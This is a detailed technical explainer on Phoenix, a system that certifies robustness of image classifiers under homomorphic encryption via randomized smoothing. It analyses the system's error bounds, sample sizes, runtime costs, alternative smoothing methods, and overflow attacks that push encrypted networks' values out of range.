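A wide range makes it unlikely that a logit falls outside it, but also makes close logits harder to tell apart. The server rescales the logits by the width of the range before comparing them, so doubling the range would double D, and more pairs of logits would be too close. A seventh round of the polynomial g₄ would make D almost six times smaller but add four levels to the multiplicative depth.

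Jovanović and colleagues choose the range with a search that starts from the training data:

1. They run every training image through the network and keep 200 extreme cases: the 50 with the highest logits, the 50 with the lowest, and the 100 with the widest spread.
2. They alter these images with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that pushes the extreme logit further out. The altered image may lie up to a distance of 2 from the original, about six times the certified radius.
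3. They add Gaussian noise to each altered image many times and record the largest and smallest logits that appear.
4. They widen the resulting range by a small margin.

The search covers many hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones, but failing to find a larger logit does not prove that none exists. Jovanović explains that the team cannot prove the conditions will always hold for an arbitrary network, so it estimates how often they fail. An attacker might also craft an input to push the logits out of range.

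### Estimating how often the conditions fail

The estimates come from test images not used in training. For the range condition, Jovanović and colleagues count the test images for which at least one logit falls outside the range. The observed share could be below the true rate by chance, so they replace it with an upper limit from the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion. This limit is the highest true rate at which this few violations or fewer would still have a 5% chance of occurring.

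If the true violation rate were β, the chance that none of MNIST's 10,000 test images breaks the condition would be (1 − β)^10,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives β = 0.0003. With no violations of either condition, the total error bound would be 0.001 + 0.0003 + 0.0003 = 0.0016, the lowest that 10,000 test images can support at these settings. Two of the paper's MNIST networks have exactly this bound. The main MNIST network's bound of 0.0028 is consistent with about eight or nine violating images in 10,000.

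An image counts as violating the difference condition only if at least 1% of its logit lists break it. This rule is more lenient than the one for the range condition because two logits that are too close can spoil only the vote of their own noisy copy, while a logit far outside the range can ruin the whole computation.

For the remaining images, up to 1% of the votes may still be wrong. The extra 0.01 in the threshold τ allows for this. If the test shows that class k gets more than 76% of the votes in the server's count, and fewer than 1% of those votes are wrong, then k's true probability is above the required 75%.

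With 128 copies, this allowance raises the number of votes needed by just one, from 111 at a threshold of 0.75 to 112 at 0.76. The allowance matters more for large radii. The threshold cannot exceed 1, so with a 1% allowance the probability used in a certificate can be at most 0.99. For σ = 0.5, that limits the radius to 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, however many copies the server uses.

The reported bounds seem to be based on a narrower count than the difference condition describes. Taken literally, the condition covers every pair of logits, and for 92% of MNIST test images some pair was too close in at least one noisy copy. Because the copies are independent, more than half of all images must have had such a pair in at least two of their 128 copies. Two copies are enough to exceed the 1% limit, so β_D would be above one half. A value near 0.0015 makes sense if Jovanović and colleagues counted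 only near-ties between the two largest logits. That count would be enough for the theorem, because a near-tie between lower logits cannot change which class wins.

Each of the two upper limits has a 5% chance of being too low, so the theorem as a whole holds with 90% confidence. The server estimates β_R and β_D only once, so if the test images happened to be unusually easy, the stated ξ is too low for every certificate the service issues. With no violations among 10,000 images, raising the overall confidence from 90% to 99% would increase the total error bound only from 0.0016 to 0.0021.

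### A guarantee for typical inputs

Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for plaintext smoothing that holds for each input separately. Their theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the only randomness is in the noise the server draws. The chance of a false certificate is at most α for any image, however unusual.

In Phoenix, α keeps this meaning, but β_R and β_D are averages over inputs. They limit the share of images that break the conditions when the images come from the same source as the test set. Jovanović and colleagues use test images because, they note, the true distribution of inputs is unknown. The paper does not put it this way, but the form of its theorem implies that ξ does not limit the chance of a wrong result for a particular image. An image with logits far outside the range may break the range condition in every attempt. Its chance of a wrong result could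 then be close to 1, while the server still reports a bound of 0.0028.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images are brighter than those the company used for testing. The network might misread the new images, but a plaintext certificate would still correctly describe the smoothed classifier, with the same error rate as before. With Phoenix, the brighter images might push many logits out of range, and the company's estimate of β_R would no longer apply. The company could not notice the change because it never sees the scans or the logits. The hospital might notice if the decrypted answer made no sense, for example if it had several nonzero entries, but a wrong answer can also look normal.

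The same reasoning applies to tampering, one of the main reasons for wanting a robustness certificate. A deliberately altered scan is not a random draw from the source of the test images, so the estimates of β_R and β_D do not cover it. The adversarial search used to choose the range provides some protection, but it comes with no probability estimate.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) works in plaintext, using one smoothed model to choose the noise level for an image and another to classify it. Each step can fail, and the method adds the two failure probabilities, just as Phoenix adds its three. But for a fixed image, both probabilities depend only on the noise, so their sum, unlike Phoenix's, gives a guarantee for that image.

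To match a plaintext guarantee, Phoenix would need a proof that the particular image's logits stay within the limits, at least with high probability over the noise. Without that proof, the total error bound is best read as applying to the service as a whole rather than to any single certificate. For 1,000 ordinary photographs, Phoenix should return at most 12 false certificates on average. It returns about 477 certificates in total, so up to 2.5% of them could be false. The corresponding figure for the main MNIST network is about 0.3%.

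### Fewer noisy copies

The other weaknesses come from the amount of computation that encryption requires. Phoenix classifies 128 fresh copies of an MNIST image, whereas Cohen and colleagues use 100,000, a common choice in plaintext work. At 32 copies per pass, 100,000 copies would take 3,125 passes through the network instead of four.

A smaller sample doesn't make false certificates more likely, because the test then requires a larger majority. The following calculations use σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The column for 128 copies includes Phoenix's 1% allowance except in the last row, and the column for 100,000 copies has no allowance.

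| | 128 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to certify a radius of 0.34 | 112 (87.5%) | about 75,420 (75.4%) |
| Chance of a certificate if the true probability is 0.8 | 2% | almost 100% |
| Chance of a certificate if the true probability is 0.9 | 86% | almost 100% |
| Largest radius if all votes agree | 0.81 | 1.91 |

A true probability of 0.8 corresponds to a radius of 0.42, so a certificate for a radius of 0.34 would be correct. But with 128 copies, Phoenix would abstain 98% of the time. Even at a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a radius of 0.64, it would abstain about one time in seven.

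The last row uses the lower bound for unanimous votes, α^(1/n), which is 0.947 with 128 copies and 0.99993 with 100,000. Phoenix doesn't report these larger radii, so an image with all 128 votes gets the same certified radius, 0.34, as an image with 112.

The client could partly make up for this, because it can work out the exact vote count from the decrypted answer. If the server also disclosed σ and the number of copies, the client could calculate its own lower bound on the probability, and from that the radius. After subtracting the 1% allowance, 128 unanimous votes would support a radius of about 0.77. This would not weaken the test, because the procedure of Cohen and colleagues also calculates the radius after counting the votes. The guarantee would still depend on the logits meeting the two conditions.

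Other work suggests that plaintext smoothing often uses more copies than it needs. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) found that cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius for Cohen and colleagues' classifiers by only about 20% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

The loss at 128 copies is larger. With σ = 0.5, the largest certifiable radius for an image on which all the votes agree is 1.60 with 10,000 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 0.81 with 128. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a normal approximation to predict how the expected radius depends on the number of copies, and the same method can estimate the loss for less clear-cut images. For an image whose true probability is 0.9, it gives a typical radius of about 0.63 with 100,000 copies,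 0.57 with 1,000 and 0.45 with 128. Increasing the number of copies from 128 to 1,000 would therefore recover much of what Phoenix loses, but would require about eight times as many passes through the network.

The photograph network uses even fewer copies, 64. With σ = 0.25, it certifies a radius of 0.17 if the winning class gets at least 59 of the 64 votes (92%). Even if all 64 votes agreed, the certified radius could not exceed 0.32.

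### Accuracy and certified predictions

Jovanović and colleagues report the following results for their image networks. The noise is Gaussian except in the fifth row.

| Network | Noise | Accuracy | Radius | Predictions certified | Total error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | σ = 0.5 | 96.8% | 0.34 | 86.1% | 0.0028 |
| MNIST | σ = 0.75 | 95.5% | 0.34 | 78.8% | 0.0016 |
| MNIST | σ = 1.0 | 94.3% | 0.34 | 68.1% | 0.0016 |
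| MNIST | σ = 1.5 | 91.3% | 0.34 | 44.0% | 0.0018 |
| MNIST | uniform, from −2 to 2 | 93.25% | 0.5 (ℓ₁) | 62.1% | 0.0032 |
| CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.25 | 52.7% | 0.17 | 47.7% | 0.0120 |

The uniform-noise network certifies an ℓ₁ radius of 0.5, which isn't comparable with the other radii because the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. For noise between −η and η, the radius is 2η(τ − 0.5), so the winning class needs a probability of at least τ = 0.625 before the server adds its allowance.

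More Gaussian noise lowers the probability needed to certify a radius of 0.34, from 0.75 at σ = 0.5 to about 0.59 at σ = 1.5, but it also makes the digits harder to recognize. The second effect is much stronger in these experiments, so the share of certified predictions falls from 86.1% to 44.0%. The total error bound is slightly lower for the noisier networks, but only because fewer test images broke the conditions.

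Jovanović and colleagues define "certified accuracy" as the share of test images on which Phoenix did not abstain, so a confident wrong prediction counts as much as a right one. Most of the field uses the term differently. Cohen and colleagues count only predictions that are both correct and certified. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, uses the same definition but the name "certified robust accuracy".

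The difference is small for MNIST. The main network is wrong on only 3.2% of the test images, so if the smoothed classifier is about as accurate, between 83% and 86% of predictions are both correct and certified. The difference could be large for CIFAR-10, because the network is wrong almost half the time. At most 47.7% of predictions are both correct and certified. The share would be about 25% if certified predictions were right no more often than the rest, but it is probably well above that, since images with a strong majority tend to be easier to classify.

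Even the upper limit of 47.7% is far below current plaintext results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies 68.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at a radius of 0.28, well above Phoenix's 0.17, and 81.7% at a radius of 0.14, slightly below Phoenix's. Its network classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. These results use extra training images from an image generator. Without those images, the best figures are 59.2% at 0.28 and 73.2% at 0.14.

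Plaintext smoothing can also certify larger radii than Phoenix does. Sun and colleagues, who use 10,000 copies and the same α as Phoenix, report results for an existing method that removes noise from each copy before classifying it. With σ = 0.25, it correctly certifies 57.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, three times Phoenix's radius. Their own method, which chooses the noise for each image, certifies 57.5% at a radius of 0.25 and 45.3% at 0.5. It still certifies some images at radii beyond 2.

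Most of this gap comes from the size of the networks. Phoenix's CIFAR-10 network has three layers and about 0.4 million weights. The smoothing system that Sun and colleagues run combines a 50-million-parameter denoiser with an 87-million-parameter classifier, and the best network of Hu and colleagues has 512 million parameters. A plaintext certificate for Phoenix's network would be limited by the same low accuracy. Encryption contributes indirectly by restricting network size, because larger networks need more multiplicative depth and more time. Jovanović and colleagues also point to training on noisy images, which is known to lower accuracy. They expect faster encryption to make deeper networks possible.

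*LipNeXt* avoids smoothing altogether. Hu and colleagues build a network whose outputs can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate for the ℓ₂ norm as

R = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 · L),

where L is the Lipschitz constant, the most by which the list of logits can change per unit of change in the input. If L is 1 and the two largest logits are 3.0 and 2.3, the prediction is stable within a distance of 0.49. The server runs the network once, draws no noise and needs no test, so the certificate has no statistical error at all.

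Phoenix could not simply switch to this approach, although it looks attractive for encrypted inference, where every run takes a lot of computation. The learned square function that Phoenix uses between layers gets steeper without limit as its input grows, so it has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. *LipNeXt* takes the absolute value of some of its numbers, which under CKKS would need another approximate sign function in every layer. The client would also need the gap between the two largest logits, which Phoenix does not reveal.

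### Submitting the same input repeatedly

Encryption also removes a simple safeguard against misuse. This is an inference from how Phoenix works, and the paper reports no experiment testing it.

The server draws new noise for every query, so a client can resubmit an input until it receives a certificate. A plaintext service could recognize the repeated input and refuse it or return the earlier result. Phoenix's server cannot, because the encryption that protects clients' privacy also prevents it from telling any two inputs apart, as Jovanović and colleagues prove in their privacy theorem.

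The number of attempts a client needs depends on the input. If an MNIST image's true probability is just under 0.75, a certificate for 0.34 would be false. If the encrypted votes are correct, the chance of getting 112 votes for that image is about 0.00037, so the client would need roughly 1,900 attempts for an even chance of success. An image with a true probability of 0.8 would need only about 38 attempts, but its certificate would be true.

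An honest hospital has no reason to repeat a query until it gets a certificate, since it would only mislead itself. The risk is greater when the client has to show the certificate to someone else, such as an insurer, who sees the successful result but not the earlier failures. The company can count a client's queries without reading them, so it could limit their number or charge for each one. It could also lower α, although with only 128 copies this would cause more abstentions.

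## How closely Phoenix matches plaintext results, and what it costs

The total error bound is an upper estimate of how often Phoenix's approximations could do harm. Jovanović and colleagues also measured how often the approximations change a result in practice. They ran the smoothing test twice on each image with the same noise, once through Phoenix and once in ordinary plaintext with exact comparisons and a preliminary vote. They then checked whether both runs reached the same decision, either a certified class or an abstention.

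### Simulated and encrypted runs

Encrypted runs are too slow for a large test. Each MNIST image takes about 15 minutes and each CIFAR-10 image about 110 minutes, so running all 10,000 test images would have taken the machine 104 days for MNIST and about two years for CIFAR-10.

Jovanović and colleagues therefore wrote a simulation, MockSEAL, which replaces every operation of their encryption library, Microsoft SEAL, with the same operation on unencrypted numbers. It keeps all of Phoenix's approximations, including the polynomials that approximate the sign function and the averaged logits that produce the guess, and leaves out only the small random errors of CKKS. The simulation is fast enough to run on the full test sets.

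They also ran the real encrypted system on about 100 images from each dataset, because only those runs can show whether CKKS errors affect the results. They chose the images by hand so that abstentions, correct certified predictions and wrong certified predictions were about equally common. A random sample would have contained mostly easy images, whose results small errors don't change.

A test on 10,000 images with no disagreements shows, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is below 0.03%. With 100 images, the same result shows only that the rate is below about 3%. The encrypted runs can therefore rule out frequent disagreements caused by CKKS errors, but not rare ones. The selection also did not focus on images close to the passing vote count, where one wrong vote could change the decision.

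| | MNIST, simulated | MNIST, encrypted | CIFAR-10, simulated | CIFAR-10, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision as plaintext | 100.00% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Same vote counts | 100.00% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Same guessed class | 99.52% | 100% | 94.71% | 97% |
| Images with a logit out of range | 0% | 0% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Images with two logits too close | 92.08% | 97.06% | 77.49% | 82% |
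| Images with a harmful near-tie | 5.05% | 7.84% | 11.68% | 11% |

Two of the 10,000 simulated photographs led to a different decision than in plaintext, and none of the digits did. The MNIST networks trained with heavier or uniform noise agreed with plaintext on at least 99.99% of decisions.

A certificate can be false even when Phoenix and the plaintext test agree. The plaintext test can be wrong with probability up to α, and Phoenix would then make the same error because both runs use the same noise. The experiment measures only the error added by the approximations. For CIFAR-10, the range and difference conditions contribute up to 0.011 to the total error bound, or 110 images in 10,000, so two changed decisions suggest that the bound is very loose for ordinary photographs. Neither experiment used deliberately altered images.

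### Why small errors rarely change the decision

Most violations of the two conditions are harmless because argmax only has to identify the largest logit. If the two smallest of ten logits nearly tie, their comparison may return a value near 0 instead of 1 or −1. This shifts their scores slightly, but the winner still scores 9 and no other logit scores more than 7. A near-tie between the two largest logits is harmful. If their comparison returns exactly 0, both score 8, the midpoint that the final sign step cannot resolve, and each class gets half a vote.

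Argmax uses only the differences between logits, so a logit outside the range does no harm if the gap between the largest and smallest logits is no wider than the range. The gap was small enough in all 22 photographs that violated the range condition. A wider gap could have corrupted the entire result.

Most of the remaining errors don't change the result, because it depends on a count of votes. A digit needs 112 of 128 votes to pass, so one with 125 still passes if it loses two, and one with 60 still fails if it gains two. A single wrong comparison can change the result only for images within a vote or two of 112.

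The guessed class differs more often, for about 5% of the photographs, because Phoenix guesses from averaged logits. This happens mainly when the network's confidence is low, in which case both versions usually abstain. Jovanović and colleagues count two abstentions as the same decision even if the guesses differ. The client can still read the guess after an abstention, so for some of these photographs it would see a different class from the plaintext program's guess.

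### Cheaper settings for argmax

The numbers of polynomial rounds in argmax come from a worst-case analysis. Jovanović and colleagues simulated the use of fewer rounds. Each round removed would save four levels. These settings are unsound, meaning the reliability theorem no longer applies. The table shows some of their results for the main MNIST network. The depths follow from the formula for the whole computation.

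| Rounds of g₄ and f₄ in the comparisons | Rounds of g₄ and f₄ in the final sign step | Total depth | Same vote counts | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 (standard) | 2 and 2 | 53 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 6 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 49 | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| 5 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 49 | 99.93% | 99.99% |
| 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 45 | 99.20% | 99.97% |
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 41 | 89.63% | 99.77% |
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 37 | 60.93% | 97.15% |
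| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 33 | 3.00% | 25.48% |
| 6 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 49 | 0.00% | 13.92% |
| 6 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 49 | 5.97% | 1.89% |

Cutting the rounds of g₄ in the comparisons from six to three changes the vote count for one image in ten, but the decision for only 23 images in 10,000. However, logits must then be over a hundred times further apart for the comparisons to separate them reliably. Far more near-ties would therefore count as violations in a formal guarantee, and the error bound would rise sharply.

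Removing one round of g₄ from the final sign step ruins the result. The winner's value enters this step at about 0.056, and one round of g₄ followed by two of f₄ raises it only to 0.984. Each copy's vote then gives 0.992 to its winner and 0.008 to the runner-up, an error of about one vote over 128 copies. The same error in the one-hot vector for the guess can leave about −0.9 in the runner-up's slot. The client rounds this to −1 and finds two nonzero entries instead of one.

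A hospital that wants only an indication of stability could accept the cheaper comparisons. A lender that has to prove compliance could not.

### Running time and communication in 2022

Jovanović and colleagues used a machine with two Intel Xeon processors and 64 cores. An MNIST image took about 15 minutes and a CIFAR-10 image took about 110 minutes. Setting up the encryption took up to 15 more minutes, once for each new client.

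The client sends one ciphertext and receives one. The published parameters imply that the upload for an MNIST image is about 90 megabytes, because a fresh ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 131,072 coefficients of about 2,700 bits. The reply can be much smaller, around 2 megabytes, since the computation has by then used up nearly all the levels. A server cannot save time by packing several clients' images into one ciphertext, because each client has its own key.

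The next table breaks down the time in seconds, averaged over ten runs, for the MNIST network and its variants. Counting the votes and testing the result took less than one second in every case.

| Variant | Copies and noise | Network | Argmax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37 | 662 | 157 | 856 |
| One layer fewer | 31 | 233 | 159 | 424 |
| One layer more | 43 | 1,734 | 158 | 1,935 |
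| Hidden layer half as wide | 37 | 431 | 159 | 628 |
| Hidden layer twice as wide | 37 | 1,177 | 158 | 1,371 |
| Input twice as large | 33 | 740 | 156 | 929 |

The neural network takes 77% of the runtime and argmax 18%, although argmax accounts for 85% of the multiplicative depth. The network's share is so high partly because it has to run on the large ciphertexts that argmax requires.

To measure the work in each step without this effect, Jovanović and colleagues timed every type of operation at the same small depth and weighted the operation counts by those times. By this measure, the network requires 2.3 times as much work as argmax, but it took 4.2 times as long, so the same amount of work takes nearly twice as long in the network.

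An extra layer more than doubles the total time, from 856 to 1,935 seconds. Most of the increase comes from the layer's own multiplications and rotations, since the network's weighted operation count rises by a factor of 2.4 and its running time by 2.6. The four additional levels explain only the small gap between those two factors. Doubling the input size also roughly doubles the number of operations but adds only 9% to the total time, probably because the server then needs twice as many ciphertexts and can spread them over cores that would otherwise be idle.

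### What encrypted inference costs now

Phoenix appears to have no direct successor and no published rerun on newer software or hardware. The public code from eth-sri has four commits and still requires the SEAL version used in the 2022 experiments. A current estimate of its running time has to rely on studies of its separate parts, but different groups measured these on different machines, so the speedups cannot simply be multiplied.

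Jovanović and colleagues expected GPUs and dedicated chips to run Phoenix in under one second. They based this on speedups others had reported for FHE in general and did not run Phoenix on such hardware. Recently measured times on ordinary processors are far above one second, even for a single image without smoothing.

In *FHEON*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025) present a CKKS framework for image networks and test it on a consumer processor. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, classified an MNIST digit in 13 seconds with 98.5% accuracy. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, classified a CIFAR-10 photograph in 403 seconds with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for Phoenix's network. They report that a 2022 system needed 2,271 seconds and over 512 gigabytes of memory for a similar result on CIFAR-10, and a 2024 system needed 260 seconds and 15.1 gigabytes.

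Phoenix uses 72 noisy copies of a photograph, 64 for the vote and 8 for the guess. The network takes 403 seconds per copy, so running it on them one after another would take about eight hours, not counting any argmax. The copies are independent, so several machines could share the work.

#### Networks of low-degree polynomials

Phoenix's learned square function is a polynomial of degree two. Such functions need few levels, but their outputs can grow very large in a network with many layers. *ULD-Net* (Xie, Ran and colleagues, 2026) limits this growth by normalizing each image separately before each polynomial layer. Normalization subtracts the mean of the values and divides by their standard deviation, which requires computing 1/√x, where x is the variance. *ULD-Net* replaces 1/√x with a quadratic polynomial that fits it closely around the variance seen in training.

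This allowed Xie and colleagues to train a version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, that uses only additions and multiplications. On ImageNet it reached 69.79% accuracy, slightly above the original network. Classifying one encrypted photograph took 41,408 seconds (11.5 hours) on a single processor thread, which is 2.76 times faster than the best earlier network of this kind. A simpler design, VanillaNet-5, reached 72.43% in 3,469 seconds. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-18 took 647 seconds and reached 78.81%.

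A server with a core and enough memory for each of 72 copies could run the CIFAR-100 network on all of them in about 11 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for Phoenix's much weaker network. The 11-minute estimate leaves out argmax, which would need 99 comparisons instead of nine because there are a hundred classes. Training on noisy images would also reduce the network's accuracy.

#### Bootstrapping that evaluates a table

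*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) found that bootstrapping took 63% to 82% of the running time in Orion, a current CKKS system.

A newer form of bootstrapping evaluates a function while it restores the levels. The server looks up each encrypted number in a table of the function's values, so it can evaluate functions with jumps, such as the sign function. Saldanha, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *From LUT to Layer*, tested this method in CKKS on a two-layer MNIST network with 30 hidden units, close to Phoenix's 32. One digit took 65 to 72 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 130 to 150 seconds for ordinary bootstrapping followed by a polynomial. With 100 hidden units, the table method took 95 to 100 seconds and the ordinary method took 331 to 356.

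With encryption, the 30-unit network classified 92% of the digits correctly when it used the sign function as its activation, and 78% when it used ReLU. Without encryption, it got 96% with either activation. Saldanha and colleagues tested 50 images, so each one counts for two percentage points. They also reduced every pixel to black or white, which doesn't suit smoothing well, because Gaussian noise turns the pixels back into continuous values.

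They leave argmax to the client, but a table could also replace the sign polynomials inside an encrypted argmax. The method supports tables for values of up to 14 bits, or 16,384 entries. A table of that size spread over the interval from −1 to 1 could separate MNIST logits that differ by about 0.017 on the scale of 140. That resolution is three times coarser than Phoenix's standard setting, but finer than the setting with five rounds of g₄, which agreed with plaintext on 99.99% of decisions.

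All the comparisons for 128 copies involve 11,520 numbers, which would fit in one of Saldanha and colleagues' ciphertexts. An argmax might then need only two table lookups, one for the comparisons and one for the final sign step. Their lookups took about 50 seconds each, though a 14-bit table might take longer. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

#### Sending the difficult steps to the client

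SAFHIRE, a system by Biswas and colleagues, needs no bootstrapping. The server computes only the weighted sums of each layer under encryption. The client decrypts the result, applies ReLU exactly, then encrypts the output and sends it back for the next layer. The server shuffles the values before sending them to the client, to make its weights harder to reconstruct.

With a GPU, SAFHIRE ran ResNet-20 on a CIFAR-10 image in as little as 25.7 seconds, even over a slow internet connection. SAFHIRE does not use CKKS, the encryption scheme Phoenix uses, so this time does not show how fast Phoenix's operations would be on a GPU.

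The design also conflicts with Phoenix's aims. The client has to stay online throughout and does part of the computation that the company's guarantee depends on. Communication for ResNet-20 can reach 170 megabytes per image, or about 12 gigabytes for 72 noisy copies.

### Smoothing with fewer runs of the network

Certifying an image with fewer noisy copies would also reduce computation. Three methods from 2026 replace thousands of runs of the network with one or a few. The reduction would be smaller under encryption because Phoenix already packs 32 noisy digit images into each pass, so going from 160 copies to one would reduce five passes to one. It would be larger for a network whose input fills most of a ciphertext. A method with a single copy would also lose the protection of the vote count, so one harmful near-tie could change the result.

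#### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. The method runs the network once and computes its Jacobian, a table of how strongly each internal feature responds to each pixel. It treats the network as a straight-line function near the image to derive the spread of the logits under noise. It then converts this spread into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. Sampling takes little time because each sample has only one number per class. A CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5.

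Almost every step would be hard under encryption. The Jacobian depends on the encrypted image, so the server would have to compute it homomorphically for every query. The conversion needs exponentials and a division. The server would then have to draw random samples from a distribution with encrypted parameters and run argmax on each sample.

The certificate is also weaker than it looks, because its confidence level covers the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution but not the error from approximating the real network. Lin and colleagues bound part of that error only for small noise and up to an unspecified constant. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies certifies 4.8% of images correctly at a radius of 0.25, while their method certifies 83.4%. A gap this large suggests that most of the additional certificates hold only for the approximation,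 not for the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues defined.

#### A network that predicts the vote

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. It first runs the ordinary procedure on the training images and records how often each class wins, then adjusts a copy of the original network until the copy reproduces these shares.

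The surrogate sometimes predicts too high a share, so Park and colleagues correct it with a separate set of images. For each one they compare the predicted share q with a reliable lower bound obtained from noisy copies. From these differences they choose an offset δ large enough to cover nearly all of them. The certified radius for a new image is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

If q − δ is above one half, the surrogate's class also matches the smoothed classifier's, with the same stated probability. In tests, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. One run of the surrogate replaced up to 10,000 runs under ordinary smoothing. After about 100,000 queries, the surrogate has saved more computation than its preparation took.

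Under encryption, the server would have to turn logits into shares, which normally takes exponentials and a division, and then find the largest share. It would not need to compute Φ⁻¹ because, for a fixed radius, it could calculate the required share in advance, just as Phoenix does with the passing vote count, and subtract it from the largest share.

The approximations might be less harmful here than in Phoenix. The proof works for any fixed function q, even an inaccurate one, so the company could choose the offset δ using the same polynomial version of the surrogate that it runs under encryption. The offset would then also account for the polynomials' errors, though not for those of CKKS. But the guarantee is an average over images like those used to choose δ, so it doesn't cover a tampered scan. Phoenix's estimates for the range and difference conditions don't cover one either.

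#### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the vote with a simple rule, called a proxy. They add noise to the image once, run the network and approve the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing test on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and choose a value at which the proxy rarely approves images that fail it.

The guarantee limits false approvals to a chosen rate, 5% in the experiments, averaged over images. It holds even if an adversary alters each image within the radius, because the threshold is set using a tighter limit. For a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the permitted rate on unaltered images falls from 5% to 2.7%. For a radius of 0.5, it falls to 0.4%, so the proxy has to reject many more predictions. On ImageNet, the proxy approved 56% of predictions at the smaller radius and 29% at the larger one, compared with 70%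 and 55% for full smoothing.

The certification step needs one run of the network instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies, so the whole procedure takes 51 runs instead of 2,000. Another version reduces computation further by taking both the label and the score from a single noisy copy.

This method looks easiest to encrypt. The server could select the winning class's score with a one-hot vector, subtract the threshold and let the client check the sign, much as Phoenix does with vote counts. But the client would learn the exact score, which reveals more about the model than a vote count does. The 50-copy vote for the label would also require two successive argmax steps, which Phoenix avoids by averaging logits, while the less computationally intensive version needs only one. A false-approval rate of 5% is also far above Phoenix's total error bounds of 0.28%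 for digits and 1.2% for photographs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose running the full test only when the proxy rejects an image, which recovers the certificates of ordinary smoothing with about 2.4 times fewer runs. A server computing on encrypted data cannot do this on its own because it cannot read the proxy's result. It would have to run the full test every time, or wait for the client to decrypt the result and request the full test. That request would reveal to the server that the proxy had probably rejected the image.

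## Inputs that push an encrypted network out of range

Phoenix's argmax works only if the logits stay within limits that its designers estimated from sample images. Many other encrypted networks depend on such estimates in every layer, because they replace each activation function with a polynomial that approximates it only over a chosen interval. Kern and colleagues showed in 2026 that realistic inputs can push values outside these intervals and make the output meaningless. This overflow attack, as they call it, does not break the encryption or expose anyone's data. They also developed a way to build encrypted networks for which no such input exists.

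### Why one neuron can ruin the output

Between −1 and 1, the fourth-degree polynomial that comes closest to ReLU is approximately

p(x) = 0.034 + 0.5x + 0.965x² − 0.533x⁴.

Inside the interval, the polynomial differs from ReLU by at most about 0.034. Outside it, the x⁴ term dominates. For inputs of 2 and 3, ReLU returns 2 and 3, but the polynomial returns −3.6 and −33. Higher-degree polynomials fit better inside the interval and usually diverge faster outside it.

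The error grows with each layer. If the next layer applies the same polynomial to −33, the result is about −630,000, and one more layer gives about −8 × 10²².

CKKS cannot hold a number whose scaled integer is larger than half the modulus. The integer wraps around, and the decrypted value looks almost random. The limit falls during the computation because each rescaling removes part of the modulus. If 60 bits of modulus remain and the scaling factor takes up 45 of them, the largest number CKKS can hold is roughly 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

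An enormous number in one slot can also corrupt the other slots. Before encryption, CKKS converts the whole vector into the coefficients of a single polynomial, and each coefficient depends on every slot, so one such number can make all the coefficients wrap around. Only the client can discover the failure, after decryption, because the server's computation always returns some ciphertext.

### Finding inputs that overflow

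Designers usually choose the intervals by running sample data through the unencrypted network and recording the smallest and largest values that reach each activation. Some double the observed range or use one wide, fixed interval for every activation. None of these methods guarantees that inputs outside the sample will stay within the intervals.

To find an input that pushes the network out of range, Kern and colleagues randomly alter an ordinary input, then use projected gradient descent to move the numbers inside the network away from the middle of their intervals. They run this search on the original network because the polynomial version is numerically unstable outside its intervals. The two networks behave almost identically until a number leaves its interval, so an input that works on one usually works on the other.

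The tests covered four networks that use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The attacked inputs came from different data than the inputs used to set the intervals.

| Network | Data used to set intervals | Data attacked | Permitted changes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | Half of the HELOC dataset | The other half | 15% of each feature's range | 0.05% |
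| Handwritten digits | MNIST | USPS, another digit collection | Rotation by 23°, shift by 20%, pixel noise of 5/255 | 12.3% |
| Photographs, small network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, newer photographs of the same kind | Rotation by 17°, pixel noise of 15/255 | 0.1% |
| Photographs, deep network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Rotation by 17°, pixel noise of 15/255 | 46.7% |

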